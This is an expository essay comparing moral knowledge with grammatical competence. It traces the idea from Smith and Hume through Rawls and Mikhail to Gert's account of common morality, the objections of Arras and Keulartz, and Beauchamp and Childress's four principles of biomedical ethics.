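# Common morality and the grammar analogy: how people apply moral rules they cannot fully state, and how those rules might be recovered

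## What it means to compare morality with grammar

Some philosophers use the term "common morality" for the moral norms they believe are shared by all moral agents, meaning everyone who can answer for what they do. Several of these philosophers compare knowing morality with knowing a native language, a comparison known as the grammar analogy or the linguistic analogy. A fluent speaker follows the rules of English without being able to state most of them, and on this view an ordinary person judges lies, injuries and broken promises in much the same way. The moral philosopher's task is then like the linguist's, to write down a system that people already use.

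The order of English adjectives is a small example of such knowledge. Native speakers say "the big red dog" and hear "the red big dog" as wrong, but according to The Conversation's *Beware the bad big wolf*, most of them have no idea why. The writer Mark Forsyth told New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) that when the young J. R. R. Tolkien wrote about a "green great dragon", his mother told him he couldn't have one. When he asked why not, she didn't know. Foreign learners have to memorise the order, usually as a list: opinion, size, age, shape, colour, origin, material, purpose. The Christian Science Monitor's *Explaining the 'royal order' of adjective placement* reports that native speakers are often delighted to find how flawlessly they follow it.

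"Flawlessly" overstates how well the list works. "Bad" is an opinion and "big" is a size, so the list predicts "bad big wolf", but people say "big bad wolf". A reader quoted in Language Log's *Big bad modifier order* found the claim about Forsyth's rule "iffy". A defender of the list can call "big bad wolf" a fixed phrase, or add a rule about vowel order, as in "tick-tock" and "ding-dong". Either way, the defender is revising the stated rule to fit what people already say.

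### What a linguist's grammar is

A schoolbook rule such as "never end a sentence with a preposition" prescribes how people ought to talk, and pupils who already speak the language break it every day. A linguist's grammar describes the language through explicit rules from which one can derive the sentences that fluent speakers accept, including ones nobody has uttered yet, and none that they reject. Noam Chomsky, who led linguistics to this approach in the 1950s and 1960s, called such a grammar "generative". As the legal scholar Mikhail (2011) points out in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, the word means little more than "explicit", in that the linguist can state the principles so that they serve as premises of a derivation.

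Linguists test a proposed grammar by working out which sentences it allows and asking native speakers whether those sentences sound right. The sharpest test is a minimal pair, two cases alike in all respects but one. "It is easy to please John" is good English, but "It is eager to please John" is not, unless "it" refers to something in particular. A grammar that treats "easy" and "eager" alike is therefore wrong. "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please" have the same shape, but John is the one being pleased in the first and the one doing the pleasing in the second. English speakers understand this difference, though few were ever taught it.

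Minimal pairs, which are examples that differ in only one respect, can be used to study moral rules as well as grammatical ones. Suppose someone breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to help an injured stranger, and in a second version breaks it to keep watching television. If people excuse the first and blame the second, whatever principle they are using must depend on the reason for breaking the promise, and a theory on which every broken promise is equally wrong does not describe their judgments. Moral cases are harder to match than sentences, though, because readers fill in what a story leaves out. When they read about an injured stranger, they may also assume that no one else was near enough to help.

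Speakers' reactions are imperfect evidence of what they know about their language. Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, what the speaker actually says and understands, which also depends on memory, attention and tiredness. For example, "the rat the cat bit died" is fine, but "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died" sounds like nonsense on first hearing, even though it repeats the same construction inside itself. Linguists therefore attribute the difficulty to the listener's memory and don't change the grammar. A theorist with a failing grammar could misuse this explanation by attributing every awkward reaction to performance, so it needs independent support, such as evidence that people accept the sentence once they have time to work through it on paper.

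By analogy, moral competence is the knowledge a person uses to make moral judgements, and moral performance is what the person actually judges or does, which is also affected by inattention, bias, fatigue and self-interest. For example, a father might excuse his own son for something he would condemn in the neighbour's son. Whether this is a lapse in performance or a result of his principles cannot be told from his verdict alone. It is a lapse if he would judge the two boys alike on a calmer day, but if he would not, his principles may favour kin.

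Asking him for his principles may not settle it either. Mikhail distinguishes operative principles, which produce a person's judgements, from express principles, which the person states when asked to explain or justify those judgements. Tolkien's mother had an operative principle about the word order in "a great green dragon" but no express one. A teacher who forbids final prepositions but uses them in conversation has an express principle that is not operative. Someone can likewise explain a verdict by saying that lying is always wrong, and still approve of a white lie.

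### Three claims that share one comparison

People who compare morality with grammar may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The modest claim, held by the philosopher Bernard Gert, is that people use a moral system they cannot fully state. In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, Gert writes that competent people must know the language of their society but need not be able to articulate its rules. Likewise, moral agents must know which kinds of action morality prohibits, requires, discourages, encourages and allows, but need not be able to articulate the rules they follow. As evidence, he points out that nobody has to deliberate before condemning a man who hurts others simply because he dislikes them, and that most moral matters are so uncontroversial that people make no conscious decision about them. Gert went on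 to write the system out, and expected readers to find nothing surprising in it.

The methodological claim, made by the American political philosopher John Rawls, is that we should test a moral theory against people's judgements, as we test a grammar against speakers' judgements of sentences. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971 and later revised, Rawls (1999) asks for more than a list of our judgements. He wants principles which, when added to our beliefs and our knowledge of the circumstances, would lead us to those judgements. Unlike Gert, he expected a correct account to go well beyond the norms that people cite in everyday life, and he thought it might eventually need fairly sophisticated mathematics. The disagreement affects what counts as confirmation. If Gert is right, people should recognise the system as soon as someone shows it to them, much as English speakers recognise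 the adjective list. On Rawls's view, they may not recognise even a perfectly accurate description, as most speakers would not recognise a technical account of "easy" and "eager".

The strong claim is that humans have an innate moral faculty. An abstract for a 2024 University of Oslo seminar describes this faculty, universal moral grammar, as specific to morality and as both enabling and constraining the moral competence that adults acquire. The philosopher Susan Dwyer proposed a version in 1999. Mikhail (2011), in *The Basic Elements of Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, argues that the theory of moral cognition can usefully follow parts of Chomsky's theory of universal grammar, the inborn knowledge that on Chomsky's account lets a child learn any human language. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2020), in *Reviving Rawls' linguistic analogy*, ask whether a universal moral grammar allows each child to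 build a particular one. The strong claim also leads them to ask whether different moral grammars are as incomprehensible to each other's users as Chinese is to an Italian, whether brain damage can disrupt moral competence and leave other reasoning intact, and how the machinery evolved. They also raise an argument central to Chomsky's own case, that if a child's experience is too limited to account for the judgements she makes, she must have brought something to it.

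Neither the methodological claim nor the strong claim follows from the modest one. Knowledge can be tacit and still be entirely learned. English speakers say "in the morning" but "at night", and few could explain why, but nobody supposes they were born knowing the difference. People also know without instruction how close to stand to a stranger, and the distance varies between countries. Showing that some tacit knowledge is innate requires evidence about what children hear and see, and about what a general-purpose learner would conclude from the same material.

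The methodological claim also fails to follow for another reason. A manager's hiring decisions might all fit a principle he has never put into words, such as a preference for people with his own accent. An accurate description of that principle would give nobody a reason to hire that way. Similarly, a utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, can accept that most people judge by an unstated system and reply that the system is mistaken. The same reply to a linguist would be absurd, because fluent speakers as a group can hardly be wrong about what is grammatical in their own language. The main objection to Rawls's method stems from the question of whether people as a group can be wrong about morals.

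The strong claim does imply something like the modest claim, because a faculty of the sort Mikhail has in mind would work by principles that the people who have it cannot simply state. The methodological claim does not depend on innateness. Rawls writes only that people develop a sense of justice under normal social circumstances. He adds that there is no reason to think this sense can be derived from "the more obvious learning principles", which allows for Dwyer and Mikhail's view without endorsing it.

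### From Smith to Rawls

The comparison is older than modern linguistics. In one of its best-known early uses, in *The theory of moral sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith likened the rules of justice to the rules of grammar because both are precise and accurate. He likened the rules of the other virtues to those that critics lay down for sublime and elegant writing, which are "loose, vague, and indeterminate". A person can repay a debt to the penny, as a writer can make every verb agree with its subject, but no rule fixes exactly how much gratitude a favour deserves. Smith's comparison was not about tacit knowledge, and it would hold even if every speaker could recite the whole grammar, so it gives little support to the modest claim.

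Adam Ferguson, another Scottish philosopher, came much closer in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), very nearly making the modest claim two centuries before Gert. He observed that the peasant and the child reason, judge and speak with a consistency that perplexes the logician, the moralist and the grammarian when they look for the principle behind it. David Hume had already made another part of the later argument in a passage from *A Treatise of Human Nature* that Mikhail quotes at the head of his chapter. Hume reasoned that our duties are in a sense infinite in number, so nature cannot have planted each one in us separately, and a few general principles must lie behind them all. Linguists argue in the same way from the unlimited number of sentences that a speaker can understand.

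Rawls also starts from the "potentially infinite number and variety of judgments" that people are prepared to make. Mikhail notes that when Rawls published a procedure for testing moral principles in 1951, he modeled it on inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports a conclusion. Rawls turned to linguistics in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he cited a book that Chomsky had published in 1965.

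Rawls's comparison is fairly narrow. He compares the problem of describing our sense of justice (our skill in judging things to be just or unjust and in giving reasons) with the problem of describing a native speaker's ability to recognise well-formed sentences. In both cases, the theorist looks for clearly stated principles that yield the same judgments the person makes. Linguists had found that this requires theoretical constructions that go far beyond the rules speakers can quote, and Rawls presumes that moral theorists will find the same. He does not argue that everyone shares one sense of justice. He writes that, for the purposes of the book, only the views of the reader and the author count, and that an account of one educated person's sense of justice might be a good beginning.

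He says one may think of moral theory "at first" as the attempt to describe our moral capacity, but he stresses that this view is provisional. People who see their own principles written down may want to change their judgements.

### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

A linguist building a grammar would disregard the reactions of a half-asleep informant. Rawls similarly sets aside moral judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other. The rest are considered judgements, made by people with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. Mikhail takes this to be Rawls's way of separating moral competence from moral performance.

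Critics object that discarding judgements because a person is unsure of them may defeat the aim of describing that person's moral capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. Filtering by confidence would remove the judgements that might have led this person to better moral views. The filter also does not exclude judgements for their content, so it can admit grossly wrong ones that a calm, well-informed and disinterested person holds with confidence.

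Even considered judgements seldom fit a tidy set of principles. Someone who believes that promises must always be kept, but approves of missing a promised lunch to help the injured stranger, will probably have to amend the principle. In other cases people give up the judgement, as an employer who thinks it fair to pay women less for the same work may do when he finds that no principle he is willing to defend supports the difference. Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches when principles and considered judgements, after adjustments in both directions, fit each other. The idea derives from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who argued in 1955 that we justify rules of inference by their fit with the inferences we accept, and correct each to fit the other.

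Mikhail insists that reflective equilibrium is strictly a state of affairs, though philosophers commonly call it a method, and that Rawls gives two accounts of it. Section 4 of *A Theory of Justice* is about which principles are justified. There, a theorist reaches equilibrium while trying to justify the original position, an imagined situation in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be in the resulting society. In section 9, a person reaches it after weighing rival descriptions of his or her own sense of justice and either revising some judgements or keeping them. This second account concerns the principles that describe us. Rawls moves between the two without noting the difference, so it is easy to read him as alternating between psychology and ethics.

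In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person may revise their moral judgements very little. They consider only principles that more or less match the judgements they already make, and smooth out the irregularities. The result could fairly be called a grammar for one speaker, and *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* draws that parallel directly. Wide reflective equilibrium requires the person to consider every description to which their judgements might plausibly conform, together with all the relevant philosophical arguments. Rawls admits that nobody can finish that task, but he holds that moral philosophy is concerned with the wide kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reflective equilibrium as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy today.

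The comparison with grammar is weaker for wide reflective equilibrium. An English speaker will reject even an elegant theory on which "the red big dog" is correct, but a good argument that distance makes no difference to what we owe a starving child may change someone's mind. Rawls allows that a person's whole sense of justice could undergo "a radical shift". In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he conceded that a linguistic theory, however natural its principles seemed, could conceivably change our sense of correct grammar but was unlikely to change it very much. He cut that passage from the revised edition but kept the comparison.

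## Gert's description of the moral system people already use

Gert published a first version of his system in 1970 and revised it for decades, but he remained sure that readers would recognise it as their own. In *Morality versus Slogans*, Gert (1989) tells readers that if he seems to have written anything profound, they have misunderstood him.

Gert expected agreement because he thought people already know the moral system. In *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, Gert (2011) points out that adults hold even high-school students responsible for how they behave. It makes no sense to blame people under rules they cannot understand, so he concludes that the students must know the moral system as they know their language, well enough to use it. If readers needed a philosophy class to follow a moral theory, it would be describing some other system. Gert thinks people who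 behave badly know the system too, since a hypocrite has to know what morality prohibits to condemn it in others.

In *Comments on Gert*, the philosopher Jozef Keulartz, a critic of the project, fairly describes Gert's aim as turning the "know how" of competent moral agents into explicit "know that". Gert thought the result would help people facing a new or controversial decision. In *Common Morality*, a lecture at a United Nations conference in 2009, he told his listeners that he could not give a complete account in thirty minutes and referred them to two books, one of 188 pages and one of 434.

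Gert tested shorter accounts of morality much as a linguist tests a grammar. His favourite target was the Golden Rule, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you." In one example, he wakes at home and sees a burglar downstairs. If he were the burglar, he would not want anyone to call the police, so under the Golden Rule he should go back to bed. The rule also requires a householder to buy from every encyclopedia salesman who comes to the door, since in the salesman's place he would want the sale. People who object that the rule means something more sensible are drawing on moral knowledge they already had.

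### A public system with no referee

Gert calls morality a public system, meaning a system of conduct that everyone it applies to understands, and that it is not irrational for any of them to accept being guided and judged by. Gert's clearest example is football, whose players all understand the aim of the game and its rules and can judge one another by them. Football applies only to people who are playing, but morality applies to everyone who is responsible for what they do, and nobody can opt out.

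Gert argues that because everyone must understand common morality, no fact known only to some people can be essential to it, since moral agents who had never heard of that fact could not understand what they were answerable for. Every religion bases its authority on particular historical events, which not everyone knows about. Its requirements can therefore belong to a particular morality, meaning the norms of one culture, religion or profession, but not to common morality.

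Morality is also an *informal* public system. Like a football game in the park, and unlike a professional match, it has no referee. The players in the park can keep going as long as they agree about nearly everything. Gert observes that when people cannot agree about an issue such as abortion, and society needs a rule, they leave it to courts and legislatures. These decide what people may legally do, but the continuing debate shows that the moral question remains open. Voting cannot settle it either, since a majority can vote to deprive a minority of a freedom without justification. Gert thinks a vote is a good way to choose between options that are already morally acceptable.

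### Harms, rules and ideals

The moral system Gert describes starts from harms, which he defines as things that all rational persons avoid unless they have an adequate reason not to. He lists death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. A person who cuts off an arm to win a 25-cent bet is therefore irrational. Rational persons can differ about whether to avoid almost anything else. Gert's example is books, which nobody needs a reason to avoid. He admits that he has no argument for the list and says that a reader who understands it and still disagrees might as well stop reading. He allows that rational persons can rank the harms differently, as when one seriously ill patient would rather die than live in severe pain and another would rather live.

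Each harm has a rule against causing it, and Gert reads some of these rules broadly.

| Harm | Rule | What the rule also covers |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Do not kill | Causing permanent loss of consciousness |
| Pain | Do not cause pain | Mental pain, such as anxiety |
| Disability | Do not disable | Loss of mental and volitional as well as physical abilities |
| Loss of freedom | Do not deprive of freedom | Taking away resources or opportunities to act |
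| Loss of pleasure | Do not deprive of pleasure | Taking away sources of pleasure |

Five more rules prohibit deceiving, breaking promises, cheating, breaking the law and neglecting one's duty. Breaking one of these rules once may hurt nobody, but harm always results when people generally ignore the rule. Gert uses "duty" to mean what a job or other social role requires. Roles cannot create a duty to do something morally unacceptable, so a getaway driver has no duty to help bank robbers escape, even if they have paid him.

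All ten rules apply to everyone, and all have exceptions. Gert complains that people confuse "universal" with "absolute" and conclude that a rule with exceptions cannot apply to everyone.

The moral system also includes ideals, which encourage people to prevent or relieve the same five harms. Gert would enforce only the rules, because a person can obey all of them, all the time, towards everyone. Even a sleeping man obeys the rules against killing, deceiving and robbing, but he is not relieving anyone's pain. When awake, he still cannot relieve everyone's, so he has to choose whom to help. If the law punished people for failing to follow the ideals, almost everyone would be liable to punishment almost all the time. Gert concludes that someone who never follows any ideal is not morally good but need not be immoral.

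A person's role can determine whether a moral rule requires an act or a moral ideal only encourages it. Gert imagines a car salesman who believes that his company's advertisements are false. He must not repeat the false information to make a sale, but exposing it would be following an ideal, so he does nothing immoral by keeping quiet. A scientist who discovers that her employer has published false data about a drug, and who cannot get the company to correct it, has a professional duty to report it. If she lacks the courage to do so, she breaks the rule about duty and acts immorally.

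### Deciding when to break a rule

Since every rule has exceptions, most of the work lies in identifying them. Gert describes a procedure with two steps. The person considering a violation first describes it using only its morally relevant features, which are the answers to ten questions. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. Which rule does the act break?
2. What harms does it cause, avoid or prevent?
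3. What does the person harmed believe and want?
4. Does either party have a special duty to the other?
5. What goods does the act bring about?
6. Does it prevent someone from breaking a rule?
7. Does it punish someone for breaking one?
8. Is there a morally better alternative?
9. Does the person act intentionally, or only knowingly?
10. Is it an emergency?

The ninth question separates a torturer, who intends to cause pain, from a dentist, who knows that drilling will hurt but doesn't intend the pain. None of the ten questions is about who is friends with whom. Two violations with the same ten answers are of the same kind, and Gert insists that anyone who favours a violation when a friend commits it against a stranger must also favour it when a stranger commits it against a friend.

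The person then estimates what would happen if everyone knew that this kind of violation was allowed, and what would happen if everyone knew that it was not. Gert calls willingness to accept the first outcome "publicly allowing" the violation, so this step can be called the publicity test. Someone who breaks a rule but would not publicly allow others to do the same makes an exception for himself, which Gert calls arrogant. In an earlier version of the theory, quoted in the 2025 psychology review *Intelligence and Moral Development*, the exception covered cases in which a person "would publicly advocate violating" the rule. That requirement is stronger, since someone may be willing to let others do something without recommending it.

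The test resembles Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which Gert paraphrases as a ban on doing anything you could not will everyone to do. He thinks this is too strict. Nobody could will that everyone refuse to be the first to arrive at a party, because there would be no parties, yet refusing is not immoral. Under his test, one considers only what would happen if people knew they were free to refuse, and enough guests would still turn up on time. In any case, arriving late does not normally break any of the ten rules, so nobody has to justify it.

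Three cases of one person hurting another illustrate the test's three possible results. No rational person would publicly allow people to cause pain just for fun, so doing this is unjustified. Every rational person would publicly allow someone to cause pain when it is necessary to save the sufferer's life and the sufferer consents, and Gert calls such a violation strongly justified. If the sufferer refuses consent, rational people disagree about whether to allow the violation, so it is only weakly justified. The last two cases are close to a minimal pair, since they differ only in the answer to the third question, and that difference is enough to turn agreement into disagreement. Gert thinks this explains why informed consent matters so much in medicine, where doctors cause pain and disability and take away freedom "all the time".

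### A broken promise and a doctor's lie

According to Gert, everyone accepts that a person may break a trivial promise in order to help someone who is injured, so the procedure should easily give that result. Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend at the cinema, and on the way she finds a cyclist lying in the road with a broken leg. If she stays, she breaks her promise and deprives her friend of an evening's pleasure, but she spares the cyclist pain and perhaps a lasting disability. The friend wants to see the film, but would hardly want her to abandon the cyclist for it. She has no special duty to either of them, and she is neither preventing nor punishing a violation. She knows she is letting her friend down but does not aim to, and it is an emergency. Whether there is a better alternative depends on the details. If an ambulance crew were already at work, she could go on to the cinema.

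If everyone knew that people may break trivial promises when someone is injured and needs help, a few people would wait for friends who never came. Trust in promises would barely suffer, because people already assume this exception. If everyone knew that breaking a promise was forbidden even then, passers-by would keep their appointments and leave injured people without help. No impartial person would prefer that, so breaking the promise is strongly justified.

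This verdict means only that she *may* break the promise, not that she must, because relieving pain is an ideal. In a footnote, Gert mentions a duty that arises when someone is in a unique position to help another person avoid serious harm and can do so without significant sacrifice. She may well have that duty on an empty road, but probably not on a busy street where a dozen others could stop.

Most people may keep what they know to themselves, but doctors have a duty to give patients their diagnosis and prognosis, so Gert counts a doctor's silence as deception. Suppose a doctor tells a patient her scan was clear when it showed a slow-growing cancer, because the truth would make her anxious. He breaks the rule against deceiving and neglects his duty. He spares her anxiety, which counts as pain, but takes away her chance to choose a treatment or put her affairs in order, which is a loss of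 freedom. She has never said she would rather not know. He deceives her intentionally, there is no emergency, and he has a better alternative, which is to tell her gently and help her with the anxiety.

The lie fails the publicity test, although the doctor might still think it worthwhile if he considered only this patient, especially if no treatment would help and she would never find out. If everyone knew that doctors may say "the scan was clear" to calm people down, hearing it would no longer calm anyone, including patients whose scans really were clear. Public permission would remove the benefit that was supposed to justify the lie, so the lie is unjustified. This matches what Gert writes about withholding a diagnosis when the consequences of telling the truth are not serious. When the patient is at serious risk of suicide, he thinks a doctor may be justified in withholding the diagnosis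 and, if necessary, in lying.

The two cases also show how far Gert's procedure is from a generative grammar, whose verdicts follow by derivation alone. Someone using the procedure has to estimate how people would behave if they knew that a kind of act was allowed, and then decide which outcome is worse. Gert thought it would be dangerous to provide a system that people could apply mechanically, because some moral problems have no single correct answer.

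### Disagreements that remain

Gert thought that most moral disagreements are really about facts. In 1989, after seven years on a hospital's ethics committee, he reported that every moral disagreement he had met there rested on a factual one. He took the same view of the debate at the time between supporters of nuclear disarmament and supporters of "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan for a missile defence, because both sides wanted to save the world but disagreed about what would save it.

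Gert holds that people who agree on all the facts can still disagree for four other reasons, and that argument cannot always settle these disagreements. One reason is that people rank harms differently. A motorway speed limit takes away millions of drivers' freedom to travel at between 100 and 130 kilometres an hour, a small loss, but probably reduces deaths and injuries. People can reasonably differ about whether the exchange is worth it. Another reason is that people differ about whom morality protects besides moral agents. Some include embryos and some include animals, and those who deny embryos full protection disagree about how much protection they have, if any.

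Another source of disagreement is people's expectations of one another. Gert notes that people disagree widely about whether it is acceptable to deceive someone to avoid hurting her feelings. Those with a darker view of human nature may expect that generally allowing such deception would greatly damage trust, while others expect that it would do less harm than the hurt feelings it prevents. Finally, people may interpret a rule differently. They may disagree about whether dyeing one's hair counts as deception, in which case it needs a justification beyond wanting to do it. More seriously, they may disagree about whether a doctor who switches off a ventilator at a competent patient's request has broken the rule against killing. Gert traces these differences of interpretation to the other three sources.

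These allowances could make the description too easy to defend, because its defenders can count agreement as confirmation and attribute any disagreement to one of the four sources. To guard against this, a researcher could identify the source independently, for example by asking people to rank freedom against the risk of death and then checking whether the ranking predicts which speed limit they favour. If people who ranked the harms alike, and agreed on everything else that Gert lists, still reached opposite verdicts, that would be evidence against the description.

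### Objections to the description

The bioethicist John Arras doubts that Gert was describing a moral system people already use. In *The hedgehog and the Borg* (2009), he objects that Gert tends to find in common morality what Gert himself put there. A description of what everyone does needs anthropological evidence, but Arras instead finds phrases such as "everyone agrees". He also asks why, if the agreement is so overwhelming, thinkers as able as Kant and John Stuart Mill failed to see it.

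The grammar analogy offers an answer to the question about Kant and Mill. A fluent speaker can write a terrible grammar, and a great philosopher could likewise judge cases as everyone else does but misdescribe how he does it. The analogy does not remove the need for evidence, because linguists get theirs by asking other speakers. Gert invites his readers to test the outline by checking whether it yields the moral judgements they always make. But he adds "assuming that you are good moral people", which would let him discount any reader who reports a different judgement.

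Arras is most suspicious of the publicity test. He doubts that rational people in all times and places have judged their actions this way. The test first struck him as sheer stipulation, and on reflection as a standard move in philosophical theories of right action, close to Kant's. Gert concedes that people do not explicitly use the procedure, yet he also says that it makes explicit a procedure they use all the time. In Mikhail's terms, Gert is claiming that the test is an operative principle, one that produces people's judgements. Showing that the test matches people's verdicts would not establish this, since a different process might produce the same verdicts.

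Some experimental evidence suggests that people reason in a similar way. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people about a lake where a powerful new fishing hook does no damage if a few people use it but wipes out the fish if many do. Participants found one man's use of the hook less acceptable when many others wanted to use it than when few did, and children showed comparable patterns of judgement. Because the number of people who *wanted* to use the hook made a difference, participants seem to have considered what would happen if everyone felt free to use it, which is closer to Gert's test than to Kant's.

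The experiment only partly supports Gert. It found this reasoning in a case where his procedure would not require the man to justify himself, since using a new hook does not obviously break any of Gert's ten rules. Levine and colleagues also treat universalising as one of several mechanisms, alongside thinking about rules and outcomes, whereas Gert makes his test part of justifying every violation. A closer experiment would use a lie or a broken promise and vary only what would happen if everyone knew it was allowed.

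More specifically, Arras objects to Gert's treatment of helping others. Gert accepted a general duty to help only after pressure from the philosopher Dan Brock, and only where the helper is in a unique or nearly unique position to help, the harm is very serious and helping is almost no burden. Arras would relax the last condition so that people must help unless doing so is terribly or unfairly burdensome. This duty would bind anyone in those circumstances, so he sees no conflict with impartiality. He also denies that liability to punishment separates rules from ideals. Some jurisdictions punish people for failing to help, and few people would want to punish someone for publicly embarrassing an acquaintance for fun, even though that causes pain and so breaks a rule.

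Gert's remaining argument, as Arras reports it, is that impartial rational people would find a wider duty to help others too great a restriction on their freedom to live as they see fit. Arras replies that this depends on which people Gert means, since the roughly one billion who live on a dollar a day or less might well rank food and medicine above freedom from interference. But Gert claims to describe the morality people already use, so Arras's objection needs evidence about what people judge to be wrong. If most people think that a man does wrong when he lets a child drown to save an expensive suit, Gert has drawn the line between rules and ideals in the wrong place.

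Arras also disputes Gert's claim that morality does not change. Gert wrote that nobody discusses whether doctors may deceive patients into joining an experiment that cannot help them, because everyone knows this is not allowed. In 1963, however, Chester Southam and his colleagues injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly, debilitated patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York. Arras recounts that Southam had federal funding and the full support of the medical profession, and that what shocked people at the time was that the state successfully charged him with unprofessional conduct. Arras expects Gert to reply that the rules stayed the same while people's views of what was morally relevant changed. But the list of relevant features is part of Gert's system, and Southam's profession apparently did not consider the patients' wishes relevant, though they are the subject of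 the third question on that list.

A defender of Gert could call this a failure of performance. Medical researchers had an interest in overlooking their patients' wishes, and the same doctors might have objected if someone had overlooked their own parents' wishes. That guess is reasonable, but supporting it requires evidence of how the doctors judged cases in which they had nothing to gain.

Carson Strong, another bioethicist, examined Gert's own attempts to apply the system to medical cases and concluded that it is unacceptable as a way of resolving even relatively uncontroversial ones. Gert answered him, Strong replied, and Gert (2006), in *A Reply to Carson Strong*, blamed the continuing dispute on unacknowledged disagreement about the facts of a case or the meaning of the words used to describe them. Gert may have been right, but the ten questions are meant to expose such disagreements,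 and two specialists were still misunderstanding each other after exchanging several papers.

This counts more against the procedure as a practical tool than against the description. Gert says that people seldom need the procedure, because their intuitions are usually reliable, and that it helps most in persuading others or defending a decision. A native speaker who consulted a grammar book before every sentence would also do badly, but that would not show that the book was wrong. But if the procedure gives the wrong answer in an easy case even when people agree on the facts, the description is wrong too.

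Keulartz argues that Gert's system leaves out distributive justice, meaning fairness in how benefits and burdens are shared. Gert says that an employer who rejects qualified applicants because of their race deprives them of freedom, but that hiring a better-qualified person does not normally deprive the others of an opportunity. Keulartz thinks this judgement relies on an unstated principle that fairness requires employers to consider every qualified candidate equally and look only at relevant qualities. He adds that Gert cannot distinguish racial discrimination from preferential hiring meant to redress it, because both cause the same amount of harm. Yet nearly everyone condemns racial discrimination, while people disagree about preferential hiring.

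The publicity test gives Gert a partial answer. Even if one rejected applicant suffers as much as another, the effects of everyone knowing that employers may exclude a despised group would differ greatly from the effects of everyone knowing that they may favour a previously excluded group. People could well agree about the first policy and disagree about the second, which is the pattern Keulartz describes. This does not show that people condemn discrimination because of what would happen if it were generally allowed. They may simply find it unfair, in which case Gert's system would give the right verdict but misidentify the reason for it.

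Keulartz's broadest objection is that even a single common morality is unlikely to have only one correct description. He follows the philosopher Richard Rorty, who held that descriptions differ in how useful they are for a given purpose. Linguists face a version of this problem, because two different grammars can allow exactly the same sentences. Similarly, if two descriptions of morality yield the same judgements, either would serve someone who wants only to predict those judgements. Predicting them is not enough for Gert, because he says that his account makes explicit the system people really use.

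Rival descriptions of common morality sometimes give different verdicts, however, and people's judgements about those cases can help to decide between them. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress also claim to describe a morality that everyone shares, but they count rescuing people in danger as a duty. Gert treats it as an ideal, with one narrow exception.

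## Beauchamp and Childress on shared moral norms

Beauchamp and Childress's textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, came out in 1979 and organised medical ethics around four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not causing harm), beneficence (preventing harm and doing good) and justice. In the early editions they looked to philosophical theories for the source of these principles. In the fourth edition, published in 1994, they first drew them from common morality, a morality that everyone shares. Arras dates the change to the third edition of 1989, but Azambuja and Garrafa (2015), in *The common morality theory in the work of Beauchamp and Childress*, compared the editions and found the idea absent from the first three. Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, also gives 1994.

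Gert probably had a lot to do with the change. In 1990 he and the philosopher K. Danner Clouser published a critique of the book, in which they coined the name "principlism" for the practice of using principles in place of moral theory and particular moral rules. They mocked converts to bioethics who chanted "beneficence", "autonomy" and "justice" like a mantra. Beauchamp and Childress adopted the name and thanked both critics in the preface to the fourth edition. Gert, Clouser and the psychiatrist Charles Culver wrote in a 2006 book that they found it "somewhat ironic" that principlism now rested on common morality, which they had been using to criticise it.

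The change gave principles authority over moral theories. Clouser and Gert had read Beauchamp and Childress as justifying rules by principles, and principles by moral theories. Azambuja and Garrafa report that by the fifth edition, Beauchamp and Childress would doubt a theory that rejected one of their four principles and keep the principle. Linguists similarly doubt a grammar that rules out sentences everyone accepts.

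### What the shared morality contains

The seventh of the eight editions of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* defined common morality as norms of conduct "so widely shared that they form a stable social compact" (quoted in *How "moral" are the principles of biomedical ethics?*). Beauchamp and Childress have changed their minds about who shares these norms. In the fourth edition, the norms were those that society approves. The fifth said they were shared by "morally serious" people, and editions from the sixth on say they are shared by everyone committed to morality, a qualification that critics call circular.

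Rules of obligation are the most familiar part of common morality. Beauchamp (2016), in *A Defense of Universal Principles and Common Morality in Biomedical Ethics*, gives six typical ones: do not kill; do not cause pain, suffering or distress; prevent evil or harm from occurring; rescue persons in danger; tell the truth; and nurture the young and dependent. The sixth edition's list, as Arras reports it, also includes keeping promises, not stealing, not punishing the innocent, obeying the law and treating all persons with equal moral consideration. Many of these rules match Gert's ten, but Gert would not put preventing harm on the same list as not killing.

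Common morality also includes standards of character. The sixth edition of *Principles of biomedical ethics* lists nonmalevolence, honesty, integrity, truthfulness, fidelity, lovingness and kindness. In a later edition, Beauchamp and Childress (2019) devote a chapter to moral character, covering both virtues and moral ideals. Moral ideals go beyond what anyone is required to do. Human rights are part of common morality too, and Beauchamp pairs them with obligations. If a patient has a basic right to give informed consent to treatment, someone has an obligation to obtain it.

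Beauchamp calls the four principles only a "slice" of common morality. He and Childress chose them as a framework for medicine, and he says that, unlike Gert, they have not begun to set out all the universal norms.

| Principle | What it requires | Where it applies in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | Respecting people's decisions and their capacity to make them | Informed consent |
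| Nonmaleficence | Not causing harm | The maxim "first, do no harm" |
| Beneficence | Preventing and lessening harm, providing benefits, and weighing benefits against risks and burdens | Public health programmes |
| Justice | Distributing benefits and burdens fairly | Choosing research subjects, funding health care |

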